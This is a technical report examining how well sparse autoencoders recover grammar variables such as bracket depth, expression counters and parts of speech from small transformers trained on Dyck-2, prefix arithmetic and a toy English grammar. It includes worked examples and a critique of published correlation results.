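# Testing sparse autoencoders on formal languages: Dyck-2, probabilistic grammars and what they show about interpreting text models

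## Sparse autoencoders, grammars and the need for a known answer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to something a person can name, such as a part of speech or a topic. For a model of ordinary text, however, nobody knows which concepts the dictionary should contain, so there is no known answer to check it against. Researchers can get around this by training small language models on artificial languages whose rules they wrote themselves, then comparing the dictionary with those rules. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, brought this kind of test to SAEs trained on text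 models.

### Activation vectors and superposition

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in an artificial language, single symbols. It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention component, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each component adds its output to the vector it received, so the vector at any position is a running sum of what the model has computed there, called the residual stream. The activation vectors discussed in this report are the values of the residual stream between blocks. After the last block, a matrix converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates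 these scores and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives a probability for every possible next token.

The individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We have even less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything, since one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that follow without changing what the model computes.

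A leading explanation for neurons of this kind is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five input features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together, and a layer can store many more features this way because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and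 colleagues add that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

If it does carry over, one can try to recover the underlying features by looking for a set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) explicitly takes this step and identifies the task with sparse dictionary learning, a much older problem. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract many interpretable directions from a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023). By mid-2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

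### How the autoencoder works

For an activation vector x with d coordinates, an SAE with h latents computes

SAE(x) = W_dec σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has h rows, and each row measures how strongly x points in one direction. The bias b_enc shifts these measurements, and σ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the latents. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent, and these columns form the dictionary. The output is the sum of the columns, each multiplied by its latent, plus a bias b_dec. The ratio h/d is the expansion factor, and Menon and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

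Training minimises the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between x and SAE(x). With this loss alone, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions could reproduce every input perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part, and we would learn nothing from it. Training therefore also needs a way to force most latents to zero.

The older method, the L1-regularised SAE, adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of the absolute values of the latents (their L1 norm) times a constant λ that the researcher sets. A top-k SAE has no penalty. It keeps the k largest latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer top-k partly because it fixes the number of active latents directly, whereas an L1 penalty requires a search for the right λ. Another reason is that the L1 penalty pulls every active latent towards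 zero, even those that should be large. They also found that top-k gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. It has two dimensions, four latents and k = 1. Both biases are zero, and each encoder row equals the matching decoder column. The input is x = (1.3, 1.5).

| Latent | Dictionary entry | Encoder output | After ReLU | After top-1 |
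|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.14 | 0 | 0 |

Decoding gives 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.188, 1.584), which misses x by a squared distance of about 0.02. Latents 1 and 2 also had large values before the top-1 step, although x lies almost entirely along entry 3. This is called interference. If the SAE had kept all three positive latents, the output would have been (2.488, 3.084), nearly twice the input. An L1 penalty would also cause shrinkage. With only latent 3 active, the value that minimises squared error plus penalty is 1.98 − λ/2, so λ = 0.2 lowers it to 1.88 even though 1.98 fits the input better.

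### Interpreting latents without a reference

Training produces numbered but unlabeled latents. To interpret one, a researcher typically collects passages on which it is active and proposes a label for what they have in common. Gao and colleagues warn that this can create an "illusion" of interpretability, because labels tend to be too broad. Their example is a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "any instance of *stop*" gets a high score from an automated grading method because it covers every case where the latent is active. The method gives too little weight to the many cases where the label applies but the latent is inactive. They expect the problem to grow as SAEs get larger and their latents more specific.

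More careful labelling would help with that, but it would not tell us whether the dictionary has the right entries, and researchers have not settled what a right entry would be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any. They observe that *cat* and *car* seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two, but this intuition is hard to turn into a criterion. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out that we cannot diagnose *why* an SAE scores badly without knowing the language model's true features.

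Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures. Gao and colleagues wrote part of the missing list by hand, as 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, and checked whether some latent predicted each answer. They concede that this rests on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Other measures test how well a verbal description predicts when a latent is active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review evidence that gives reason for caution about such scores. SAEs whose dictionary directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, though they were worse at controlling a model's behaviour on specific tasks. The measures themselves need checking, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that this requires SAEs whose true quality one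 can compute, which is possible only on synthetic models.

The most direct synthetic test uses no language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, add together a few at a time to make artificial activation vectors, train an SAE on these vectors and compare its dictionary with the original directions. They call this a lower-bound test. The data are built to satisfy the assumption behind SAEs, so a design that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several kinds of SAE accounted for about 70% of the variance in such data but recovered almost none of the true directions. Success on this test is harder to interpret, because the activations come from a random number generator and nobody knows whether those of a trained network have similar statistics.

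An alternative is to train a real network on data the researcher controls. For example, a model trained on lists of chess moves has to keep track of the position, which the researcher can always work out from the moves. In the chess experiments that Shi and colleagues summarise, the best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 on a measure of how well single latents classify properties of the board. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained with the correct answers, scored 0.98 on the same activations. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised transformer scored 0.11. The trained model therefore contained the information, but the SAEs recovered much less of it than the probes did. Researchers can't draw that conclusion about an unlabelled concept in a model of web text, because they have no correct answers to compare against.

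### Grammars that supply the reference

Formal grammars allow the same control over text. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) has terminal symbols, which are the tokens of finished strings, and nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders. One nonterminal is the start symbol. The grammar also has rules for replacing a single nonterminal with a sequence of symbols. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each nonterminal add up to 1. "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its nonterminal regardless of the symbols on either side. To generate a string, one starts with the start symbol and keeps replacing nonterminals, choosing rules at random according to their probabilities, until only terminals are left.

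Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested strings of two kinds of bracket, needs a single nonterminal S. One version lets S become (S), [S], SS or nothing at all, each with probability 1/4. A short derivation runs

S → (S) → ([S]) → ([])

The derivation applies three rules, so its probability is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. It produces both the string and a complete set of annotations. The number of brackets still open after each token is 1, 2, 1 and 0. The first token pairs with the fourth and the second with the third. In a grammar of simple English sentences, the rules would also fix the part of speech of every word. These are grammar variables, and a computer can calculate them for any number of strings. Researchers can therefore test a hunch such as "this latent responds to deep nesting" by measuring the correlation between the latent's activation and the true depth across thousands of tokens.

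The grammar determines how the text was generated, but not how the model works internally. Several procedures can generate the same strings, and Menon and colleagues acknowledge that each of their languages has equivalent reformulations. They chose the variables that seemed most intuitive for a model that generates text from left to right. If no latent matches depth, the SAE may have missed it, or the model may represent nesting in some other form. A very accurate model leaves less room for doubt, because it must carry enough information to close the right bracket at the right time. Even then, the grammar variables are only strong candidates for what the model represents.

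### Earlier tests in vision and language

Researchers first used known answers in work on images. They were training autoencoders to separate the independent factors behind a picture, and they generated the pictures from a list of factors, such as an object's shape, size and position, so that they could check whether the autoencoders had separated them. According to Menon and colleagues, this work exposed limits that ordinary photographs would have hidden, including Locatello and colleagues' (2019) proof that reconstruction alone cannot identify the true factors.

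For language, a close precedent is *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023). Jumelet and Zuidema studied methods that explain a model's output by scoring how strongly pairs of input tokens interact, to find out which are faithful to the model's reasoning and which merely look plausible to a researcher. For the Dyck-2 test, they generated a corpus of 15,000 strings, made corrupted strings by changing one bracket, and trained a small recurrent network to tell the valid strings from the corrupted ones. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. They argued that a network can solve the task completely only by using the rules of the language, so a faithful method should report a strong interaction between each bracket and its partner. Their score is 1 when the true partner always ranks first and about 0.5 for random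 rankings.

The results depended heavily on what replaced the original tokens. Group ablation, a simple method, replaces two tokens at once and records how much the output changes. It scored 0.684 when the replacement was a vector of zeros and a perfect 1.000 when it was the corresponding bracket of the other type. Archipelago, a more elaborate method, never exceeded 0.554 with any replacement tested. A researcher working only with natural text could have picked any of these combinations and found its output reasonable.

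Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a much larger language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and used an automatic parser's analysis of each sentence as the reference. The ranking changed, with group ablation using replacements sampled jointly from a corpus falling from 0.938 on Dyck-2 to 0.491, about the level of chance, while the zero vector rose from 0.684 to 0.702. They suggest that either the small test did not predict behaviour on the large model, or it did and RoBERTa relies less on that kind of sentence structure than they had expected. Nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa really uses for natural language, so the results don't settle which explanation is right.

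Menon and colleagues applied this type of test to the vectors inside the model instead of pairs of input tokens. They trained transformers with two blocks and 128-dimensional activations on three PCFGs: Dyck-2, a language of arithmetic expressions (Expr) and a small fragment of English. More than 99% of the strings these models generate are valid. The SAEs take the output of the first block as input, so one can compare each latent with the grammar variables. One can also feed the SAE's reconstruction into the second block, with or without changing a chosen latent, and see what the model generates.

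## What the Dyck-2, expression and English grammars make known

Menon and colleagues print the rules of their three grammars but give the probabilities only in their published code. The rules alone determine which strings are valid, and a reader can use them to work out the grammar variables of any string by hand.

### Dyck-2 and its stack

The rules for Dyck-2, with vertical bars between alternatives, are

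```
S  → S S | B1 | B2
B1 → ( S ) | ( )
B2 → [ S ] | [ ]
```

They generate the same strings as the earlier one-symbol version, apart from the empty string. To check a string, one reads it from left to right and keeps a stack, which is a list where items are added and removed only at the end. Each opening bracket goes onto the stack. Each closing bracket removes the last item if their types match; otherwise the string is invalid. The depth is the number of items on the stack.

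| Token | Stack afterwards | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| `]` | `(` | 1 |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 |
| `(` | `( [ (` | 3 |
| `)` | `( [` | 2 |
| `]` | `(` | 1 |
| `)` | empty | 0 |

Depth shows whether a bracket is still open, but not which type must close next. The depth is 2 after both `( [` and `[ (`, but the next closing bracket must be square in the first case and round in the second. Counting the two types separately doesn't distinguish these cases either, because both counts are 1 in each. A machine with one counter per type would accept the crossed string `( [ ) ]`. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) explains that strings like this belong to a different language, Shuffle-Dyck-2, in which each type must balance but the types may cross.

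Menon and colleagues describe the variables they expected to find, including depth, as "both necessary and sufficient" for generating the data. For Dyck-2, this is true of the stack but not of depth alone.

### Expr and its counter

Expr is a language of arithmetic in prefix notation, where the operator comes before its arguments and brackets are unnecessary. Its rules are

```
S → O | D
O → U S | B S S | T S S S
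D → 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9
```

U, B and T each become one of three operators, which take one argument for U, two for B and three for T. The number of arguments a token takes is its arity, and digits have arity 0.

Following an expression requires only a counter of how many expressions are still missing. The counter starts at 1, because the whole string is one expression. Each token supplies one missing expression and adds a new one for each of its arguments, so the counter changes by the token's arity minus 1. The string is complete when the counter reaches 0. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) use the same update for Boolean expressions in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) also lists a grammar of this form among the languages that a machine with counters can recognise.

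Menon and colleagues use the following unfinished string as a prompt in one of their experiments.

| Token | Arity | Change | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 |
| un2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| tern1 | 3 | +2 | 3 |
| dig8 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| bin0 | 2 | +1 | 3 |
| tern2 | 3 | +2 | 5 |
| bin2 | 2 | +1 | 6 |
| bin2 | 2 | +1 | 7 |
| dig6 | 0 | −1 | 6 |
| dig7 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
| dig5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |

Four more expressions are needed, and four digits would be the shortest way to supply them.

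The rules also imply, though Menon and colleagues do not discuss it, that the next token has the same distribution at every counter value above 0, unless the generator filters strings by length. After any prefix, the generator still has to expand one S symbol for each unit of the counter, and each S follows the same rules with the same probabilities. The prediction changes only at a counter of 0, where the string ends, so a perfect model of Expr has to recognise that point.

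### The English grammar

```
S  → NP VP
NP → Pro | N | NP Conj NP | Adj N
VP → V | V NP | VP Conj VP | VP Adv
```

A sentence is a noun phrase (NP) followed by a verb phrase (VP). Nouns, pronouns, adjectives, verbs, adverbs and conjunctions have ten tokens each, which makes a vocabulary of 60. The grammar leaves out agreement, verb endings and relative clauses. "Old dogs chase them quickly" has one of the permitted patterns. The rules allow these continuations:

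| Last token | What can come next |
|---|---|
| Adjective | Noun |
| Verb | Anything except another verb, or the end |
| Adverb | Adverb, conjunction or the end |
| Noun or pronoun in the subject | Conjunction or verb |
| Noun or pronoun in an object | Conjunction, adverb or the end |
| Conjunction in the subject | Noun, pronoun or adjective |
| Conjunction right after a verb or adverb | Verb |
| Conjunction right after an object | Noun, pronoun, adjective or verb |

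The last row combines two cases that a left-to-right reader can't yet tell apart. "Dogs chase cats and" may continue with "birds", which joins two objects, or with "sleep", which joins two verb phrases.

Part of speech is a much more local variable than depth or the counter. Every token belongs to one part of speech, so a lookup table can identify it from the token alone. The table above shows that correct prediction also depends on whether a noun is in the subject or an object.

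### Which language needs the most memory

Menon and colleagues list the languages in order of increasing complexity as Dyck-2, Expr and English. The printed rules give the opposite order if we rank the languages by how much memory it takes to recognise a valid string. The argument below follows from those rules and does not appear in their paper.

Let U be a pronoun, a noun, or an adjective with its noun. A noun phrase is then U (Conj U)\*, where the star means "repeated any number of times, including zero". Let K be a verb with or without a noun phrase after it. Every sentence has the form

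NP K (Adv or Conj K)\*

This is a regular expression, so a finite-state machine can check it with nine states. The phrase rules can apply to their own output, but they only make longer lists. They never put one clause inside another, as in "the rat the cat chased escaped", where the speaker has to return to an unfinished clause.

No fixed number of states is enough for Expr. After n binary operators in a row, n + 1 more expressions must follow, so the machine has to distinguish every value of n. A single counter can do this. Dyck-2 requires more, because n opening brackets can form 2ⁿ different sequences, each of which needs its own sequence of closing brackets. A stack can store the whole sequence, but with k counters that change by limited amounts at each token, the number of distinguishable situations grows only about as fast as nᵏ, which 2ⁿ eventually exceeds for any k.

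Their ranking makes more sense as one by vocabulary size, which grows from 4 tokens to 19 and then 60. English is also harder than its nine states suggest if the model has to match exact probabilities. Suppose a noun phrase becomes a joined pair with probability 1/4. A conjunction then follows the first item of the subject with probability 1/4, but follows the second item, if there is one, with probability 7/16, because longer lists have more possible derivations. Even so, a latent for adjectives is weaker evidence than the ranking implies, because it shows that an SAE can find a category of tokens, which is much easier to find than a stack.

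### The trained models

Menon and colleagues' two-block transformers have four attention heads per block. Attention heads are attention computations that run in parallel, each with its own weights that determine which tokens it takes information from. Training ran for 70,000 iterations of next-token prediction. The program generated new strings at every iteration, so the models had no fixed corpus to memorise.

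Their rate of more than 99% valid strings is a limited measure, because a Dyck-2 model that always produced `( )` would score 100%. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, also checked whether their models' strings were as varied as the grammar's and had similar probabilities.

The SAE's position in the model also matters. After the first block, each vector has gone through one round of attention, and the second block can still gather information from other positions. So even a very accurate model may not hold the depth or the stack in any single vector between the blocks.

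### What the model computes

The grammar does not settle how a model works internally, so researchers have to examine the model itself. Bhattamishra and colleagues started by designing a transformer that counts. It assigns +1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing bracket, and its attention averages these values over all tokens so far. The result is the depth divided by the number of tokens, which still shows whether the depth is zero, positive or negative. That is enough to check that the brackets balance. They then trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and examined the smallest ones that generalised well. For Shuffle-Dyck-2, coordinates of the attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length. They got the same correlation for Boolean prefix expressions, with the counter in place of depth.

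The difference between depth and the ratio of depth to position matters when matching latents to variables. A depth of 4 gives a ratio of 0.5 at the eighth token and 0.1 at the fortieth, so an SAE could recover the ratio perfectly and still have no latent that closely follows depth. A researcher who tested only depth would conclude that the SAE had missed something, even though it had recovered the variable the model uses.

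The ratio could also explain a latent that Menon and colleagues found in Expr, which is active when exactly one expression is missing. They take the latent as strong evidence of a counter, because the alternative procedure they consider is much more convoluted. But the rules imply that one expression is missing, and the counter is at 1, exactly when the average arity so far is 1. For example, another of their prompts has ten tokens with arities 2, 1, 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0, which add up to 10, and its counter is at 1. An attention head that averages arities could supply this signal without a running count. Bhattamishra and colleagues would call that an indirect form of counting, so the two explanations are close, but they predict different activations at other counter values.

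Models with equal accuracy can also have learned different solutions. All of Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformer variants scored 100% on Boolean expressions of up to 50 tokens. At 101 to 150 tokens, the variant without explicit position information scored 99.8%, while the one with a separate code for each absolute position scored 51.3%.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, found that models have similar freedom in how they process languages that need a stack. Earlier researchers had reported attention heads that focus on the last unclosed bracket, as one would expect if the model imitated a stack. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings with two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and fewer than 28 tokens. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of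 their attention patterns did not look like a stack.

Across models trained from 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on one test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

They also proved that a transformer can generate the language with uniform attention in its second layer. If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, the weights can be set so that matched brackets cancel in the second layer's average. After `[ ( ) (`, for example, the average contains only "square at depth 1" and "round at depth 2". The MLP can then look up the type at the current depth. The model has access to the entire stack, but this can't be seen in the attention pattern.

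This result doesn't show that SAEs will fail on Dyck-2, because an SAE takes activation vectors as input, not attention patterns. It may even be encouraging, since the vector in the example is a sum of a few meaningful directions, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find. However, that sum appears in the second layer, after the point where Menon and colleagues applied their SAEs. In this construction, the vectors after the first layer contain only the type and depth of each bracket, so the lack of a latent for the full stack would not be evidence against the SAE.

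Allen-Zhu and Li looked directly at the vectors. Their grammars produce strings of up to 729 tokens, and a short passage usually doesn't reveal which rule produced it. Identifying the rule requires comparing many possible analyses, typically with dynamic programming, which combines solutions for short stretches into solutions for longer ones. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with the 12-layer architecture of GPT-2 small, then trained linear probes to recover the nonterminals above each token. The probes recovered them almost perfectly, even though the models were never given the grammar's structure. The attention patterns also resembled the flow of information in dynamic programming.

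This is good evidence that trained transformers can represent grammar variables linearly, as SAEs require. But later layers may not use what a probe finds, and an SAE may miss it, as in the chess experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li also chose grammars with one canonical layered description to get the cleanest results. They set aside bracket matching as too easy for their purposes because a parser can match brackets greedily, without comparing alternative parses.

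In one of their variants, each terminal symbol stands for a set of interchangeable tokens, much as "noun" stands for ten words in Menon and colleagues' English grammar. The models stored these categories in the token embeddings, the vectors they look up before the first block runs. If the English model does the same, a part-of-speech latent recovers something that was already in the input vectors, so finding one reveals little about what the first block computes.

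### How transformers represent and learn grammars

Recent theory shows that suitable representations can exist. In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) construct transformers by hand, storing each nonterminal in a linear subspace of the residual stream. The number of layers grows in proportion to the depth of the grammar. Their proof excludes recursive grammars, so it covers Menon and colleagues' three languages only with limited nesting. It also uses orthogonal directions, which avoids the superposition that makes SAEs necessary. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) treats context-free languages more generally, using transformers that apply their layers repeatedly and have extra padding tokens. It cautions that what a transformer can express does not determine what training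 will produce.

The learning process is less well understood. According to *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026), earlier work had shown that transformers approximate the inside algorithm, which calculates the probability that a nonterminal produced a given stretch of text, but had not explained how they learn to do it or how much data they need. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used probes to track learning. Early in training, the models relied on pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and used only their first few layers. Later, the most abstract grammatical information was in the middle layers, and the second half of the network refined the prediction. The variables an SAE could find in a deep model therefore depend on the layer and on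 how long the model has trained, whereas a two-block model has only one point between blocks.

*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta, 2026) uses models close in size to those of Menon and colleagues, with two blocks and 128 or 256 dimensions. Its random grammars produce strings of four tokens. A start symbol becomes two hidden symbols, each producing two tokens, and the model has to predict the fourth token from the first three.

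In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely rules, the model learned in two stages. It first learned to use the third token, which has the same hidden parent as the fourth. Much later, it learned to use the first two tokens, whose connection to the fourth runs through both hidden symbols. With V symbols in the vocabulary, the training time grew roughly as V for the first stage and V³ for the second. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has only a few likely rules, the model learned everything in a single step, and the training time grew roughly as the square root of V.

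Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta also compared models with one and two blocks on identical grammars. At the boundary between dense and sparse, only the two-block model reached the best possible loss. On very sparse grammars the two did equally well, and they conclude that no intermediate representation is needed there. So a hidden symbol can help generate the data without the model needing to represent it. Menon and colleagues' grammars look sparse, with only two to four rules per phrase symbol, but the comparison is loose because these grammars are recursive and their rules are not random.

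## Latents that match the variables of a grammar

A grammar variable can shape the data without the model representing it, so researchers have to look for it in the activations. Menon and colleagues first listed the variables they expected each model to represent: depth in Dyck-2, the number of missing expressions in Expr, and part of speech in English. They then searched their SAEs for latents that matched these variables.

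### From an explanation to a correlation

They inspected the latents by hand, comparing tokens on which each latent was active with tokens on which it was not, and wrote down a possible explanation for each, such as "active on adjectives". Each explanation predicts 1 for the tokens it covers and 0 for all others. They scored it by the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the latent's actual activations. They did this only for SAEs with high reconstruction accuracy (the percentage of generated strings that are valid when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions).

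Menon and colleagues wrote their explanations of the latents by hand. The usual method is to show a large language model some examples and ask it for a description, but they avoided this because such a model may not be familiar with their grammars. That seems right for Dyck-2, where the labelling model would have to count brackets across a long string to notice that a latent follows depth. The drawback of handwritten explanations is that the person writing them already has a list of variables in mind.

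For activations aᵢ and predictions pᵢ, with averages ā and p̄, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here is a small example with invented activations. The explanation is "depth of 2 or more".

| Token | Depth | Prediction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `]` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `[` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| `(` | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| `)` | 2 | 1 | 1 |
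| `]` | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 and the average activation is 1. The numerator is 4 and the two sums of squares are 10 and 2, so r = 4/√20, or about 0.89. The latent was active on exactly the right four tokens, so r is below 1 only because the strength of the activation varied among them.

The same activations have a correlation of 0.90 with depth itself, so on this string depth explains them slightly better than the threshold does. To choose between the two explanations, we would have to check whether the activation keeps rising as depth increases past the threshold.

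### The ten reported matches

Menon and colleagues list ten explanations with their correlations. All come from SAEs without input normalisation or other extras.

| Grammar | Explanation | Correlation | Expansion factor | Sparsity setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expr | Last token | 0.984 | 8 | L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 |
| Expr | One more expression needed | 0.972 | 2 | k = 16 |
| English | Adverbs | 0.999 | 8 | k = 128 |
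| English | Adjectives | 0.985 | 8 | k = 128 |
| English | Verbs | 0.964 | 8 | k = 128 |
| English | Conjunctions | 0.932 | 8 | k = 128 |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack of type 0 | 0.925 | 8 | k = 128 |
| Dyck-2 | Empty stack of type 1 | 0.814 | 8 | k = 128 |
| Dyck-2 | Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 | 8 | k = 128 |
| Dyck-2 | All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 0.912 | 8 | k = 128 |

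These scores are high, but a latent that detects a part of speech perfectly can get the same score as one that makes mistakes. Suppose conjunctions make up a tenth of all tokens. A latent that is active on every conjunction and nothing else would score 0.932 if the standard deviation of its strength on conjunctions were 37% of the mean. A latent that is active on every conjunction with constant strength would get the same score if about 12% of its activations fell on other words. Menon and colleagues mention that their part-of-speech latents vary in strength, so some of the shortfall from 1 probably comes from this variation rather than from errors.

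The lowest score, 0.814, is harder to dismiss. Its square is about 0.66, so the explanation accounts for only about two thirds of the variance in the latent.

Nine of the ten matches come from top-k SAEs, which the researchers found easier to interpret than L1-regularised ones. The exception is the "last token" latent in Expr, which they describe as a latent for position. It may be more interesting than that. If "last token" means the final symbol of the expression and not a separate end marker, it is exactly where the counter reaches 0, the only counter value that a perfect model of Expr has to recognise. The better-known latent, which activates when one expression is missing, tracks a distinction that doesn't affect the next token.

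### Depth thresholds and paired brackets

Menon and colleagues define a token's depth as the number of brackets left open before it, so an outermost opening bracket has depth 0. They find latents that are active above a threshold depth, which is usually greater than the average depth. In their example, the average is 8.3 and the threshold is 11.

A latent like this shows only whether the depth is above 10. It does not distinguish 2 from 9 or 11 from 20, so it cannot count depth by itself. Many such latents, with a threshold at every depth, could together form a counter because the number of active latents would equal the depth, but the listed correlations include only one threshold.

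An SAE could also produce thresholds from a model that stores depth along a single direction. A latent with a large negative bias would stay inactive up to some depth and then grow steadily, acting as a counter that starts at that depth. Menon and colleagues call their Dyck-2 latents binary, which suggests that they act as on-off switches, but a correlation of 0.924 with a yes-or-no prediction is compatible with either behavior.

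They argue that even binary latents show that the model keeps some form of counter. This is plausible of the model, since a network has to accumulate something over the string to detect that 11 brackets are open. But the SAE may still lack a latent for the count, and the accumulated quantity could be depth divided by position, as in the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues examined.

The empty-stack latents relate to bracket type. If the label means that no bracket of that type is open, they carry information that depth doesn't. When no round bracket is open but the stack isn't empty, the next closing bracket must be square. When both types are open, these latents don't indicate which one has to close first.

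Menon and colleagues also describe latents that pair brackets, mostly at low depths. The values of such a latent fall in only a few narrow ranges, and its value at an opening bracket determines its value at the matching closing bracket. Together, the two values also determine the depth. Menon and colleagues report no correlation for these latents.

Depth alone could produce this pattern, so the pattern does not by itself show that the model has found each bracket's partner. An opening bracket and its partner sit at the same level of nesting, so any latent whose value depends only on that level and on whether the bracket opens or closes will have linked values at the two ends of every pair. The last row of the table describes a latent of roughly this kind.

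The string `( ) ( )` can separate the explanations. Its two pairs are at the same depth, so a latent based on depth would link the first opening bracket equally well to either closing bracket, while a latent that identified partners would distinguish between the two closing brackets. Bracket type is another check because a latent based on depth alone would treat `( )` and `[ ]` alike. Menon and colleagues don't report either comparison.

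### Parts of speech and token identity

The English matches include the highest correlations, but they also have the simplest rival explanation, which is that the latents respond to particular tokens rather than to parts of speech. Each part of speech is a fixed set of ten tokens, so both explanations predict the same activations on every string from the grammar.

The same problem arises when researchers train classifiers on a language model's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a classifier can learn to label the embedding of "walk" as a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then train a second classifier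 on these labels. A classifier that does well on the random labels is memorising words. They define selectivity as the first classifier's accuracy on the real labels minus the second's accuracy on the random ones.

A latent that matches a part of speech is stronger evidence than a classifier that does, because the SAE is trained without labels. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten tokens from 60, so an SAE with 1,024 latents is very unlikely to match the ten adjectives by chance, and the latent must reflect something those tokens share in the model's activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) reports that parts of speech form visible clusters in the activations of a similar two-layer transformer, which supports this reading.

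So the match is evidence that the model learned to group interchangeable words, but not that the latent depends on a word's role in its sentence. The grammar has no words like "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, so it can't test whether a latent is active on only one of the two uses. It does distinguish nouns in the subject from nouns in an object, and a latent active only on subject nouns would show that the model had used the context. None of the ten matches is of this type.

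### A loose limit on active latents

Eight of the ten matches come from SAEs with 1,024 latents. In these SAEs, up to 128 latents can be active at once, which is as many as the activation vectors have dimensions.

A limit of k = 128 active latents is hardly sparse. The trivial solution with two latents per coordinate, one for each sign, takes 256 latents and stays within the limit because at most 128 are ever active. The same construction works after any rotation of the coordinates. At this k, the training objective therefore has a perfect solution unrelated to the grammar, so the objective alone can't explain why a latent would line up with adjectives. The Expr latent for one missing expression doesn't have this weakness, because its SAE could use only 16 of its 256 latents at a time.

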